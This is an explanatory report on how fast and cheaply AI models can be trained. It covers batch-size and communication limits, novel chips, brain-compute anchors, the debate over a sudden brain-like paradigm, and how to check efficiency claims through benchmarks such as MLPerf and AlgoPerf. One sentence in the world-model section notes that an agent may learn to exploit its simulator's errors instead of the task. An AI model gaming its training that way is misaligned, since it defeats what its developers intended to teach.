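The first tenfold increase in chips makes training 5.5 times faster. The second makes it only 1.8 times faster and requires 5.5 times as much arithmetic. Unless each step became faster, training would take at least 3.5 days even with unlimited chips.

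Developers can estimate the critical batch size during training by measuring the noise in the gradient. On average, the squared length of a batch's gradient is G² + V/B, where G is the length of the true gradient, V measures the variation between examples and B is the batch size. If the average squared length is 11 for batches of one million tokens and 2 for batches of 10 million, then G² is 1 and V is 10 million. The ratio V/G², called the noise scale, is then 10 million tokens, which is a rough estimate of the critical batch size. Measuring it requires almost no extra computation, because the software can compare gradients before and after the chips average them. The result is only meaningful if the learning rate is well tuned.

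In *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024) applied their own measure of the threshold to models of 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters and found that the threshold depends mainly on the amount of training data, not on model size. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) gives their fitted rule for the threshold as 22.91 × D^0.47, where D is the number of training tokens.

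That rule gives a critical batch of about 44 million tokens for Beam's 23.8 trillion training tokens, close to the 50 million that Reflection AI used early in the run. The agreement may be partly luck, since Beam is far larger than the models behind the rule. By the same rule, training on ten times as many tokens would allow batches only three times as large, so the number of steps would rise 3.4-fold. Larger runs therefore tend to take longer even when chips are plentiful. The critical batch also depends on the optimizer, and Muon's tolerance of very large batches could raise it.

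### Communication and the shortest feasible run

Once batches reach the critical size, extra chips mainly help by shortening each step. Each of Beam's 6,144 chips processed about 8,100 tokens per step. With ten times as many chips and the same batch size, each would process about 800 tokens, but the gradients the chips have to exchange would not shrink in the same way.

Suppose a three-second training step consists of 2.4 seconds of work the chips can divide and 0.6 seconds of communication that takes the same time however many chips are used. With ten times as many chips, a step would take 0.84 seconds. Beam's pretraining would then take about 6 days instead of 22, but use 2.8 times as many chip-hours. Even with more chips, pretraining could not take less than 4.4 days. These figures depend on the assumed split, which varies with the network and the software.

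Even a tiny message takes some time to arrive, and a model's layers have to run in order. If each of Beam's 52 layers needed eight exchanges of 20 microseconds per step, the delays would add up to about 8 milliseconds per step, or just over an hour across 470,000 steps. Approaching this theoretical minimum would take hundreds of times as many chips, each doing very little arithmetic between messages, so the shortest practical time for a run of Beam's size is probably several days.

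Published limits usually concern the largest training run that fits into a fixed period. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024) considers three-month runs on technology such as Nvidia's H100. Above 10²⁸ FLOP, about 3,000 times Beam's pretraining, moving data between chips starts to lower utilisation substantially, and above 10³¹ FLOP, delays make the run infeasible. Faster networks, larger workable batches or models with fewer, wider layers could raise both limits.

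### The hardware lottery

Low utilisation can outweigh a saving in FLOP. A design that needs a fifth of a transformer's arithmetic but reaches 6% utilisation instead of 40% takes 1.33 times as long to train on the same chips (1/5 × 40/6).

Sparse networks, in which most parameters are zero, often need less arithmetic without running proportionally faster. Skipping the zeros leaves the remaining numbers scattered through memory, while GPUs, the chips that do most AI training, work best on large, regular blocks. Extropic's *Z1T* (2026) notes that multiplying two matrices that are 99% zeros is not 100 times faster on a GPU. According to Human Progress' *Better Hardware Could Turn Zeros into AI Heroes*, a Stanford group built a chip for sparse networks that used, on average, one-seventieth of the energy of a CPU. A CPU is a much weaker baseline than the chips used for training.

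*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) named this effect. A research idea wins the lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks are an example, since their 2012 breakthrough in image recognition depended on GPUs. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips specialised for transformers could hold back text diffusion, which produces text by gradually removing noise.

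The effect makes negative results harder to interpret. A design that trains slowly on GPUs might do well on a chip made for it. But its supporters would have to show that the design on that chip beats transformers on the best GPUs of the day, even after counting the cost of developing the chip.

### Neuromorphic, analogue and optical chips

Analogue in-memory chips save the time and energy that GPUs spend moving parameters between memory and arithmetic units. They store each parameter as an electrical property of a memory cell. Voltages represent the inputs, each cell multiplies its input by its parameter, and the resulting currents add up along a wire. This lets the chip multiply the inputs by a whole matrix of parameters without moving the parameters. However, flaws in the cells cause persistent errors.

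*ASSERT* (2026) cites an in-memory system that improved speed and energy efficiency on image-generating models more than a hundredfold over the RTX 3090, a graphics card from 2020. Training is harder than generating images because the chip has to rewrite its parameters at every step and store small updates precisely.

Neuromorphic chips imitate nerve cells, which send brief pulses only when there is a signal to transmit. The chips save energy when few of their cells are active. Pulses are hard to combine with backpropagation, because a small change in a parameter may have no effect or may suddenly trigger a pulse. Conventional language models also keep most of their units active, which removes much of the energy saving.

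Optical chips send light through layers whose shape performs the calculation, and the layers themselves use almost no energy. *Optical Diffusion Models for Image Generation* applies this to generating images with a trained model. Electronics still have to put the data in and read the results out, which limits the gain.

MIT researchers have also designed silicon structures that calculate with heat. In simulations, the structures multiplied a small matrix by a vector with over 99% accuracy, but a language model would need millions of them, according to Live Science's *MIT designs computing component that uses waste heat*.

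### Extropic's 10,000-fold claim

Conventional circuits use signals thousands of times stronger than thermal noise, the random motion of electrons, so that the noise doesn't cause errors. Thermodynamic computers instead use the noise as part of the calculation. Demonstrations are still modest. In *The thermodynamic freedom of a thermodynamic computer*, Whitelam (2026) simulated one of these computers, which classified data about as well as a simple neural network.

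The best-known claim comes from the start-up Extropic and a co-author at MIT. IO+'s *New computer architecture aims to make AI more energy-efficient* (July 2026) reported that their design could make certain AI computations up to 10,000 times more energy-efficient. The underlying paper is *An efficient probabilistic hardware architecture for diffusion-like models* by Jelinčič, Lockwood and colleagues (2025).

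The proposed chip contains grids of random bits. Each bit's neighbours make it more likely to be on or off, with a strength that training sets. After many rounds of updates, the pattern on the grid is a random sample from what the model has learned. A chain of up to eight grids turns noise into an image step by step. Typical values from the paper give the energy for one image:

8 grids × 250 rounds × 4,900 bits × 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁸ joules

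The 10,000-fold energy saving applies to generating one image with a trained model. It does not cover training, which uses more rounds of updates. The images are small pictures of clothing from the Fashion-MNIST dataset, reduced to pure black and white. The team simulated the computer on GPUs, measured only the circuit that produces random bits, and estimated the energy used by the rest. The comparison is fair to GPUs in one respect, because it assumes they reach the manufacturer's stated efficiency.

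On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, Jelinčič and colleagues had to add an ordinary neural network, and the estimated saving fell to about tenfold. They also say it would be naive to expect their grids alone to scale to arbitrarily complex data.

Extropic's *From One to One Billion* (2026) announced that the company had finished designing a larger chip, Z1, and planned early access for 2027. In September, Extropic estimated what Z1 could save on a small, four-layer transformer-like model. Z1 would work alongside an ordinary programmable chip that handles the operations Z1 cannot.

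| Assumed utilisation of the H100 | Energy saving, Z1's own layers | Energy saving, both chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4,680× | 139× |
| 50% | 935× | 28× |
| 100% | 468× | 14× |

The saving shrinks because the ordinary chip uses 97% of the system's energy. Even the right-hand column leaves out the last step, which scores every token in the vocabulary, and the movement of data between the two chips. Running the scoring step on the ordinary chip would raise the energy per token from 0.29 to about 136 microjoules. The H100 figures exclude the same step, so the ratio for the whole model is unknown, but it could be far below 139.

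None of these figures is a saving in training time. Using less energy lowers the electricity bill and lets a developer run more chips where power is scarce, but a chip that uses a tenth of the energy at the same speed would take just as long to finish a given run.

### Ceilings and double counting

Gains from fitting a calculation to a chip are limited. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that utilisation cannot exceed 100% and that a number cannot have fewer than one bit. Beam's average utilisation was 18%, so perfect software could have sped up its productive steps by at most a factor of 5.6.

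Physics sets a more distant limit on energy use. Erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules, while a modern computer uses about 10⁻¹⁷ joules for one switching operation, according to *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023). That is about 3,500 times the minimum. A 10,000-fold energy saving on a whole task does not break this limit, because a GPU performs many switching operations for each FLOP and uses more energy to move data. A different method may need fewer switching operations and less data movement.

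New kinds of chips also compete with conventional ones that keep improving. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) reports that efficiency doubles about every two years. At that rate, a new chip ten times as efficient as today's conventional chips would be less than twice as efficient as its competitors if it took five years to reach the market.

The speed-up from low-precision arithmetic is especially easy to count twice, because it needs both new chips and new software. Suppose a company buys chips with fast 4-bit arithmetic, its engineers develop a way to train with it, and training becomes 1.5 times faster. The engineers may report a 1.5-fold improvement in algorithms, while a hardware analyst may record the same improvement in chips. Multiplying the two gives a 2.25-fold speed-up, although training is only 1.5 times faster. Measured in FLOP,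 the compute-equivalent gain is slightly below 1, since the 4-bit model needs a little more arithmetic to reach the same loss.

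## Claims that human-level or superhuman AI could be trained with far less compute

The largest efficiency claims concern AI that nobody has built. Some researchers expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly any intellectual task a person can, will need no more training compute than current models, and perhaps only a small fraction as much. Their main evidence is the human brain, which learns from far less text than a language model and runs on about 20 watts. The brain shows that efficient general learning is possible, but estimates of how much computation it performs differ by a factor of at least 10,000, and nobody knows how to reproduce the way it learns.

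### Counting the computation in a human life

People learn from roughly 10⁸ to 10⁹ words. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel assumes that a person hears and reads 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million by adulthood. Beam trained on 13.7 trillion unique tokens, almost 70,000 times as many.

The brain's computation is much harder to estimate. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods. The one he relies on most counts the signals that pass through synapses, the connections between nerve cells. The brain has about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each passes on about 0.1 to 1 signals a second. If imitating the effect of one signal takes 1 to 100 FLOP, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.

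At the physical minimum energy for erasing one bit, given in the previous section, the brain's 20 watts could power about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. If each FLOP erases at least one bit, that is also the upper limit on the brain's FLOP per second.

A thousand million seconds is about 32 years. Multiplying Carlsmith's estimates by 10⁹ seconds gives the computation in that much of a life.

| Brain computation (FLOP per second) | Carlsmith's judgement | FLOP in 10⁹ seconds | Relative to Beam's pretraining |
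|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | Low end of the plausible range | 10²² | 1/330 |
| 10¹⁵ | More likely than not enough | 10²⁴ | 0.3 |
| 10¹⁷ | High end of the plausible range | 10²⁶ | 30 |
| 10²¹ | Under 10% chance that more is required | 10³⁰ | 300,000 |

OpenAI trained GPT-4, mostly in 2022, with about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. By the central estimate, that equals the computation of 20 human lifetimes. If so, developers already have enough compute for AGI and lack only the right software, which Carlsmith warns may be very hard to create.

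Gaming graphics cards might also have too little memory. The brain has roughly 150 trillion synapses, and storing one 4-bit number for each would take 75 terabytes, while a top gaming card has 32 gigabytes. Carlsmith mentions a brain simulation whose connection strengths would have taken up about 10,000 terabytes. Its designer could not store them all and had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step.

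The argument also combines two different quantities, data and compute. The brain learns from little data but uses a lot of computation to do so. At Patel's rate, a person takes in about 370 million words in 32 years, so 10²⁴ FLOP is 2.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per word. Beam's training used 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, roughly 20,000 times less. Although much of the brain's computation goes into seeing and moving rather than language, learning from few words is clearly not the same as learning with little compute.

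### Cotra's lifetime and evolution anchors

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, at the foundation for which Carlsmith wrote his report, used this kind of estimate to forecast when developers could afford the compute to train an AI able to transform the economy. Her estimates of the compute needed, called biological anchors, included the lifetime anchor (the 10²⁴ FLOP above) and the evolution anchor, which is the computation in all nervous systems while the human brain was evolving. Cotra's report puts the evolution anchor at about 10⁴¹ FLOP. Scott Alexander's retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), gives 10⁴⁵.

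Even with the lower figure, the evolution anchor is 10¹⁷ times the lifetime anchor. The right value depends on how much of the newborn brain a developer must rediscover, and by what kind of search. Cotra gave the lifetime anchor a weight of 5% and the evolution anchor 10%. Most of the remaining weight went to estimates between the two, which assumed that developers would train a brain-sized neural network with methods like today's.

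Cotra's central date for AGI was in the 2050s, which Alexander now considers about 20 years too late. He attributes most of the error to algorithmic progress. Cotra started from the rate in Hernandez and Brown's image-recognition study and lowered it to about 30% a year, but Epoch AI later estimated a threefold gain each year. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* objects that estimating the compute AGI requires was always the hard part, and that Cotra got this seriously wrong.

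Nobody can check how much compute AGI requires until someone builds it. But GPT-4's training used 20 times the compute of the lifetime anchor and didn't produce a general intelligence, so a lifetime's worth of computation isn't enough with the methods of 2022.

### What people start with and what they take in besides words

Evolution might have done much of the brain's training in advance, but the genome is too small to store the result the way a trained model's parameters do. Its 3 billion base pairs carry two bits each, or about 0.75 gigabytes in total, compared with a terabyte for Beam's parameters. Patel therefore thinks that evolution found good learning rules and goals, and that the detailed learning happens after birth. This doesn't rule out the evolution anchor, because even a small set of rules and goals can take an enormous search to find.

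Adults also bring years of experience to any new task. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026) describes a 2018 experiment in which Dubey and colleagues disguised the monsters, ladders and keys in a simple video game so that players could no longer recognise them. People's completion time rose from under 2 minutes to over 20. A learning program on a related game hardly slowed down when it lost these cues, since it had never used them. Comparing a teenager's 20 hours of driving practice with a car company's billions of miles therefore leaves out most of what the teenager already knows.

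Patel replies that pretrained models have prior knowledge too, yet still need huge numbers of expert examples for each new skill. This is true of training but less true of learning from the input, where a language model can often use unfamiliar notation after one example.

People also learn from what they see and hear. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, estimates that the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second. At that rate, a four-year-old who has been awake for about 16,000 hours has taken in around 10¹⁴ bytes, similar to the amount of text used to train a large language model. Patel's count is far lower, at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. The estimates differ mostly in how they count video, in which each moment looks much like the last.

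Blind and deaf people receive much less sensory data, but *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* points out that their fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about new problems, is often normal. This is a strong objection to the idea that sensory data explains the gap. The same essay considers whether children learn faster because they choose what to explore. In theory that could account for the whole gap, but what children actually choose does not look especially informative.

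The brain's size could also help, because larger models need less data to reach a given loss. Patel calculates the upper limit of this effect using a scaling law of the same form as Olmo Hybrid's, with a parameter term A/N^α and a data term B/D^β. In a compute-optimal model, α·A/N^α equals β·B/D^β, so with the original Chinchilla exponents (0.34 and 0.28), the parameter term is 0.82 times the data term. Infinitely many parameters would remove the parameter term, so the data term could be 1.82 times as large at the same loss. This would reduce the tokens required by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5. For a model with as many tokens per parameter as Beam, the factor is nearer 30. Both factors are far smaller than 70,000, but the formula may not hold for models as large as the brain.

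None of these explanations seems enough on its own. Prior knowledge probably explains the most extreme comparisons, but the brain most likely also learns in a way that current models do not.

### Saving data by spending compute

The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, tests how well models can learn from about as much language as a person learns from. It limits training text to 100 million words. In the first year, the best entries beat some models trained on trillions of words on the competition's tests, which mostly cover grammar and basic language understanding. Those entries could not write programs or answer expert questions, so they did not match large models in general.

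Some leading entries had trained on the same text hundreds of times. The organisers found that scores in the 2024 round rose strongly with training FLOP, and for 2025 they limited entrants to ten passes over their training text. Two methods inspired by how children learn did poorly. Presenting easy text before hard text rarely helped, and in 2024 no entry that learned from images and text together beat the organisers' baselines.

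In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how low the loss can go when data is fixed and compute is unlimited. They used 200 million tokens, about what Patel estimates for a human childhood. Repeating the text and enlarging the model lowered the loss only up to a point, after which the model memorised its training text and got worse on new text. Weight decay about 30 times stronger than usual prevented this. They then also trained many models separately and averaged their predictions. Extrapolating to unlimited compute, they estimated that the combined method would need 5.17 times less data than their baseline to reach the same loss.

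Even with unlimited compute, a fivefold saving in training data closes little of the gap to human learning. It also raises training compute, because the developer trains several large models many times over. Distilling these models into one an eighth of their combined size kept 83% of the benefit from averaging, but the compute total must still include training the original models.

According to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, four passes over a text give almost as low a loss as one pass over four times as much new text. The developer needs a quarter of the data but processes the same number of tokens, so the estimated training compute (6ND) is unchanged.

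Synthetic text can help a model learn more from a limited collection of documents. Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write new documents on the themes of existing ones, then added its output to the training text. On question-answering tests, this recovered up to about 60% of the improvement that 20 times as much original text would have brought. The models compared were trained on the same number of tokens, but the synthetic method took extra compute to find related documents and to train and run the document-writing model.

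Lee and colleagues (2026) first trained a model on 160 million tokens of artificial patterns, each generated by a hidden rule that the model had to infer. The model then learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times faster. Such gains resemble the modest improvements from better components and optimizers, and are much smaller than the savings people infer from the brain.

### Superhuman skill in Go

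Go is the clearest precedent for the larger claim. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017) started with random moves and the rules of the game, and within three days it was far beyond the best human players. For any position, its network outputs a probability p for each move and a forecast v of the result. A search then tries out many continuations and produces better move probabilities, π. When the game ends, the result z is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and training reduces

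(z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term makes the forecast match the result, the second makes the network imitate the search, and the third keeps the parameters θ small. A better network improves the search, which gives the network better moves to imitate.

AlphaGo Zero trained without human games, but it played far more games against itself than a person could play in a lifetime. Carlsmith cites 4.9 million games of self-play, and 29 million for a larger version. Someone who played ten games a day for 30 years would play about 110,000. Training took on the order of 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of the lifetime anchor, for a single board game.

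In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), David Wu reported that his program KataGo learned by self-play with 50 times less computation than comparable methods. A comparison of GPU-days supports this figure. KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of DeepMind's approach, after 19 days on about 27 GPUs, or roughly 510 GPU-days. ELF had used about 2,000 GPUs for two weeks, or 28,000 GPU-days, which is 55 times as many.

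But the 50-fold saving is relative to ELF, whose developers wanted to reproduce an existing method rather than make it efficient. Wu also measured six of his techniques separately. Their gains ranged from 1.25-fold to 1.65-fold, which multiply to 9.1-fold. The remaining factor of about six presumably came from tuning, from starting with a small network and enlarging it, and from other differences between the two programs. Some techniques were specific to Go. For example, KataGo also learned to predict who would own each point on the board at the end, which gave it hundreds of training signals per game instead of one.

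Go programs can train in a simulator that reproduces the game exactly, takes almost no compute to run and resets instantly. They also have an undisputed score and an opponent of exactly their own strength. Someone training an AI to start companies has none of these. If each attempt took a month, 1,000 copies working in parallel would need about 400 years to make 4.9 million attempts, and experts could still disagree about why one had failed. Mathematics and programming fall between these two cases because software can check many answers automatically, and reinforcement learning has helped language models most in these fields.

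### World models as a substitute for the simulator

A world model is a network that predicts what will happen next, including after a given action. If its predictions are good enough, an agent can practise inside it instead of in the real world. LeCun argues that language models can't reach human-level intelligence because text leaves out most of how the physical world behaves, and that AI should learn this by predicting video and the effects of actions.

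He also objects to predicting every detail. Nobody can forecast how each leaf on a tree will move, and a model that tries to do so wastes its capacity. In his design, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), an encoder E turns the present scene x and the later scene y into short summaries. A predictor P learns to get from one to the other, given an action a:

error = ‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖²

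The encoder could reduce this error to zero by giving every scene the same summary, so training needs an additional safeguard against that.

LeCun's former group at Meta tested the idea at scale with V-JEPA 2 in 2025. The model learned from over a million hours of internet video and then from only 62 hours of robot recordings. It could plan the movements of robot arms in unfamiliar laboratories, where they picked up and placed new objects in 65% to 80% of attempts. The model used very little robot data, but the video it learned from would take more than 114 years to watch. LeCun has since left Meta to found AMI Labs, which develops world models.

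Other laboratories have results in games. Dreamer 4 (2025) learned a simulator of Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play, then practised entirely inside it. According to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, it was the first agent to obtain diamonds, a task with many steps, from recordings alone, and it far outperformed earlier systems that had used 100 times as much data. EfficientZero V2 (2024) scored above the human reference level on a set of Atari games, by both mean and median, after the equivalent of two hours of play. It still failed badly at some games where rewards are rare and a player must explore for a long time.

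Methods that use a learned world model need less real experience because they do more computation for each real step. At each step, the system may update the model, simulate many possible futures and search through them. This helps with robots, because real practice is slow and breaks things, but it does not reduce training compute. The world model also has errors, and an agent may learn to exploit them instead of learning the task.

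According to the same essay, as of June 2026 no world model was general enough to train an AI across the range of subjects that language models cover. The two kinds of system therefore do not yet do the same tasks, so a compute-equivalent gain over language models cannot be calculated.

### Byrnes's case for a sudden and cheap new paradigm

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain's algorithms, says he expects language models never to become AGI, but a different, brain-like kind of AI to do so. He guesses that this kind of AI could learn from scratch to human level on something like one gaming graphics card, with a thousandth of the training compute that language models used in 2022.

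Byrnes starts from the cortex, the folded outer part of the brain. It consists of about 100 million similar units, which he thinks all run more or less one general learning algorithm. The instructions for building it fit in the genome, and people with the same brain design that evolved on the savannah later invented farming, science and computers. Byrnes concludes that intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has found yet. Today's curves relating compute to performance would give no information about such a system, just as the LSTM's curve did not predict the transformer's.

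A thousandth of GPT-4's compute is 2 × 10²² FLOP, about 20 times what HRM-Text used. Spread over 10⁹ seconds, that is 2 × 10¹³ FLOP per second, near the bottom of Carlsmith's plausible range for the brain. Byrnes does not defend the one-thousandth figure in this essay. In a later exchange, he explained that he based it mainly on his view of what the brain computes, not on how little data people need.

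In practice he expects researchers to use perhaps ten H100 chips for a couple of weeks. At their combined peak of about 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, 2 × 10²² FLOP would take 23 days, so the two guesses roughly agree.

Byrnes also expects the change to be sudden. He guesses that after its first impressive results, the new kind of AI would take 0 to 30 person-years of research, and at most two years, to reach superintelligence, meaning ability far beyond that of humans in nearly every field. Language models became useful early because they imitate human text, but a system that has to work everything out for itself, as AlphaGo Zero did, would look unimpressive for most of its development. Once it reached human level, a little more work and training would take it past that level. He thinks the new paradigm is "probably 5 to 25 years" away but stresses that nobody knows.

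In the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, disputes that the advance would be sudden. He expects weaker, less efficient versions to come first, which developers would run on existing large clusters and might combine with language models. He thinks that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone with a large cluster would have trained a system that automates large parts of AI research. He thinks the slow step would be improving the algorithm from a thousandth of the brain's efficiency to roughly matching it.

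He also interprets the evidence from Go differently. Go programs took many years to pass through the range of human ability. For AlphaGo Zero's method, he estimates that ten times more compute raised performance by two to four standard deviations among human players, so going from a skilled amateur to clearly superhuman, a gain of 5.5 standard deviations, would take 30 to 300 times more compute. For AI in general, he expects only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase. At that rate, the same gain would take about 40,000 times more compute.

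The two also disagree about whether imitating humans would help. Greenblatt thinks developers would add human examples to a brain-like system and get useful results sooner. Byrnes answers that a person who automatically repeated what others said would understand less. He compares language models to the Go programs that came before AlphaGo. Greenblatt points out that those programs already played quite well, so the analogy implies that language models will automate a good deal of work before the new paradigm arrives.

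Another objection is that evolution proceeds by small steps that each have to be useful, so the brain's algorithm may combine many separate inventions, perhaps 20. Researchers who found half of them would then have a weaker but still noticeable AI. Byrnes accepts that partial versions would exist, but expects them to do nothing that language models can't already do until the work is nearly finished. He adds in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that language models got most of their core efficiency from very few changes.

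Others doubt that the missing piece is so large or that training would take so little compute. A participant in the LessWrong discussion of *Foom and Doom 1* quotes Beren Millidge's view that machine learning has already "cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* grants that the code for AGI might be only a few hundred lines long, but says training it would take at least a thousand times the compute of the best gaming card. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander asks how new the paradigm would have to be. Transformers date from 2017 and step-by-step reasoning models from 2024, so the next necessary idea could be small and arrive soon.

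The brain is much better evidence for the low compute figure than for the sudden arrival, which is a separate claim. If Carlsmith's range is right, training at 10²² FLOP is possible in principle. The transformer, the best precedent for a large architectural gain, arrived more as Greenblatt describes. It was useful from the start, and by Gundlach's estimates its advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. Byrnes can answer that the transformer still learned by imitating text, which he expects the next paradigm to abandon.

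## What tests and benchmarks would substantiate a speed-up claim

Nobody can yet test how much compute a superintelligence would need, but a claim about an existing model is testable if it gives enough detail. It should state:

- the quantity saved: arithmetic, elapsed time, money or data
- the target that both models reached, such as a loss on a named text
- the scale, meaning how much training compute each model used
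- the baseline, including who tuned it and how thoroughly
- the costs counted, such as earlier training stages and teacher models

A complete claim, which another team could check, might read: "When both are pretrained on the same text with equal tuning, our design reaches a loss of 2.5 with 10²¹ FLOP, while a transformer needs 2 × 10²¹." Announcements are rarely this specific, and two recent ones show how easily readers can mistake one kind of saving for another.

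### MiniMax-M1 and BDH-CQ

In June 2025 the Shanghai company MiniMax released a reasoning model called M1 and said it cost $534,700 to train. In *China’s MiniMax debuts M1 AI model that it says costs 200x less*, Sternlicht (2025) compared this with outside estimates of more than $100 million for OpenAI's GPT-4o, but warned that nobody had verified MiniMax's claims. Even if the $534,700 is correct, it covers much less than the $100 million does.

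The $534,700 paid only for reinforcement learning, which took three weeks on 512 H800 chips, according to the company's technical report, *MiniMax-M1* (2025). That is about 258,000 chip-hours at just over $2 each. Before that, MiniMax had taken its earlier model, MiniMax-Text-01, trained it on another 7.5 trillion tokens and fine-tuned it on examples of step-by-step reasoning.

M1 has 45.9 billion active parameters, so by the 6ND rule the additional pretraining took about 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If MiniMax's chips ran as fast as DeepSeek's H800s, this would have taken 1.7 million chip-hours, or $3.4 million at $2 per chip-hour. Including this cost lowers the ratio from nearly 200 to about 26, and the total still leaves out the original training of MiniMax-Text-01.

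The same report makes a narrower claim that is much easier to check. On one 32-billion-parameter model and one set of mathematical problems, MiniMax's reinforcement learning method matched the score of a rival method, DAPO, in half as many training steps. Both methods used the same starting model, data and target.

Pathway, a company that develops alternatives to the transformer, reported a saving in the cost of running a model rather than training it. *BDH-CQ* (Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 150 million parameters that solved 29.5% of the 400 public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles at $0.0007 per puzzle. That price is for 0.85 seconds of computing on an Nvidia H200 chip at $3 an hour.

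This is the cost of running the finished model. A model that is cheap to run can still be expensive to train, especially if its developer trained a small network for a long time. Pathway keeps its full training recipe secret, so outsiders can't calculate how much compute training took or saved.

The comparison of running costs also has a weakness, because Pathway calculated BDH-CQ's cost from hardware time, while the costs of some rival models are the prices customers pay. GPT-5.6 Luna, which scored 34.2% in its "low" setting, cost 57 times as much as BDH-CQ until OpenAI cut its price by 80%. It then cost 11 times as much, although neither model had changed.

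Press reports differ on how far Pathway has scaled up the design. Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* describes a 600-billion-parameter version as a plan. TechRadar's *Tiny 150M AI model runs 11X cheaper than ChatGPT* says that early experiments with 1 to 600 billion parameters follow scaling laws like the transformer's. Even if they do, similar scaling laws do not show that the design needs less compute to train. To show that, Pathway would have to publish both scaling curves and the compute used for each point.

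### Three existing speed tests

Public competitions measure training speed under fixed rules. They test different parts of the training process, and none was designed to measure the compute-equivalent gain of a new architecture.

| Test | Fixed | Free to vary | What a win shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLPerf Training, closed division | Model and target quality | Chips, their number, network, software | This computer system trains this model quickly |
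| AlgoPerf | Models, datasets, targets, chips | Optimizer, its settings, batch size, order of the data | This training method is fast across several tasks |
| NanoGPT speedrun | Text, target loss, chips | Architecture, optimizer, software | This whole recipe is fast for one small language model |

#### MLPerf Training

The industry consortium MLCommons runs MLPerf Training, which measures how fast systems train models to a target quality (MLCommons, *Benchmark Suite Results*). In June 2026, it added DeepSeek-V3 as its largest test model (MLCommons, 2026). The times below are from the November round, as listed in the Chinese news report *谷歌第七代自研 Ironwood TPU 交卷* (IT之家). The last column multiplies time by the number of chips.

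| Chip | Number of chips | Minutes | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB300 | 256 | 31.96 | 136 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 1,024 | 8.03 | 137 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 10,240 | 1.38 | 236 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 1,024 | 4.14 | 71 |
| Google Ironwood | 2,048 | 5.03 | 172 |
| Google Ironwood | 8,192 | 1.70 | 232 |

The 83-second DeepSeek-V3 test covers only a tiny part of training. The full pretraining run took 2.66 million chip-hours, about 11,000 times as many as the largest figure in the table. MLCommons says that another new test, GPT-OSS 20B, also uses a "representative sliver" of a full run.

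Adding chips brought diminishing returns in these results. Going from 1,024 to 10,240 GB300s made training 5.8 times faster and used 72% more chip-hours. Google reports 96% efficiency for scaling up to 4,096 Ironwood chips, but going from 2,048 to 8,192 gave only 74% of the ideal speed-up.

The results also show how much the baseline matters. With 1,024 chips, Rubin was 1.9 times as fast as the GB300, in line with the "up to 2x" in the headline of Nvidia (2026). The cloud provider CoreWeave advertises a 2.7-fold speed-up on the same model because it compares Rubin with the older GB200.

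Software also improves between rounds, which reduces training time but not training compute. In June, Nvidia needed 2.02 minutes with 8,192 GB300s. By November, it trained 46% faster with only 25% more chips. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* reports that, on unchanged hardware, software raised AMD's performance by about 20% and Nvidia's by 20% to 85%, depending on the model.

MLPerf also has an open division in which participants may enter other models, according to Jimmys Post's 2021 article *MLCommons releases latest MLPerf Training benchmark results*. A new architecture would belong there, but its training time would depend on the chips and software as well as the architecture.

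#### AlgoPerf

AlgoPerf tests training methods on fixed hardware and models. Its designers, Dahl, Schneider and colleagues, explain why it was needed in *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023). Researchers had published well over a hundred methods, and each paper claimed significant benefits, but most practitioners never used them. The main evidence for a method usually came from its inventors, who also controlled the baseline.

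Each AlgoPerf task consists of a model, a dataset, a target score and a time limit. Entrants write code that updates the parameters, chooses the batch size and orders the data, but they can't change the model. In one track, entrants specify a range of settings in advance, and the organisers try five of them and record the fastest. They repeat this five times and take the median. In the other track, a method must use the same settings on every task or tune itself during the timed run.

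*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider et al., 2025) reports the results of the first competition, held in 2024 with 18 entries. Distributed Shampoo, a matrix-based optimizer, won the track with five trials. It was about 28% faster on average than a tuned relative of AdamW, and the published times for each task indicate that this means 28% less training time, a speed-up of 1.39 times. In the other track, only Schedule-Free AdamW beat the baseline, by about 8%. No entry in either track reached the target on every task.

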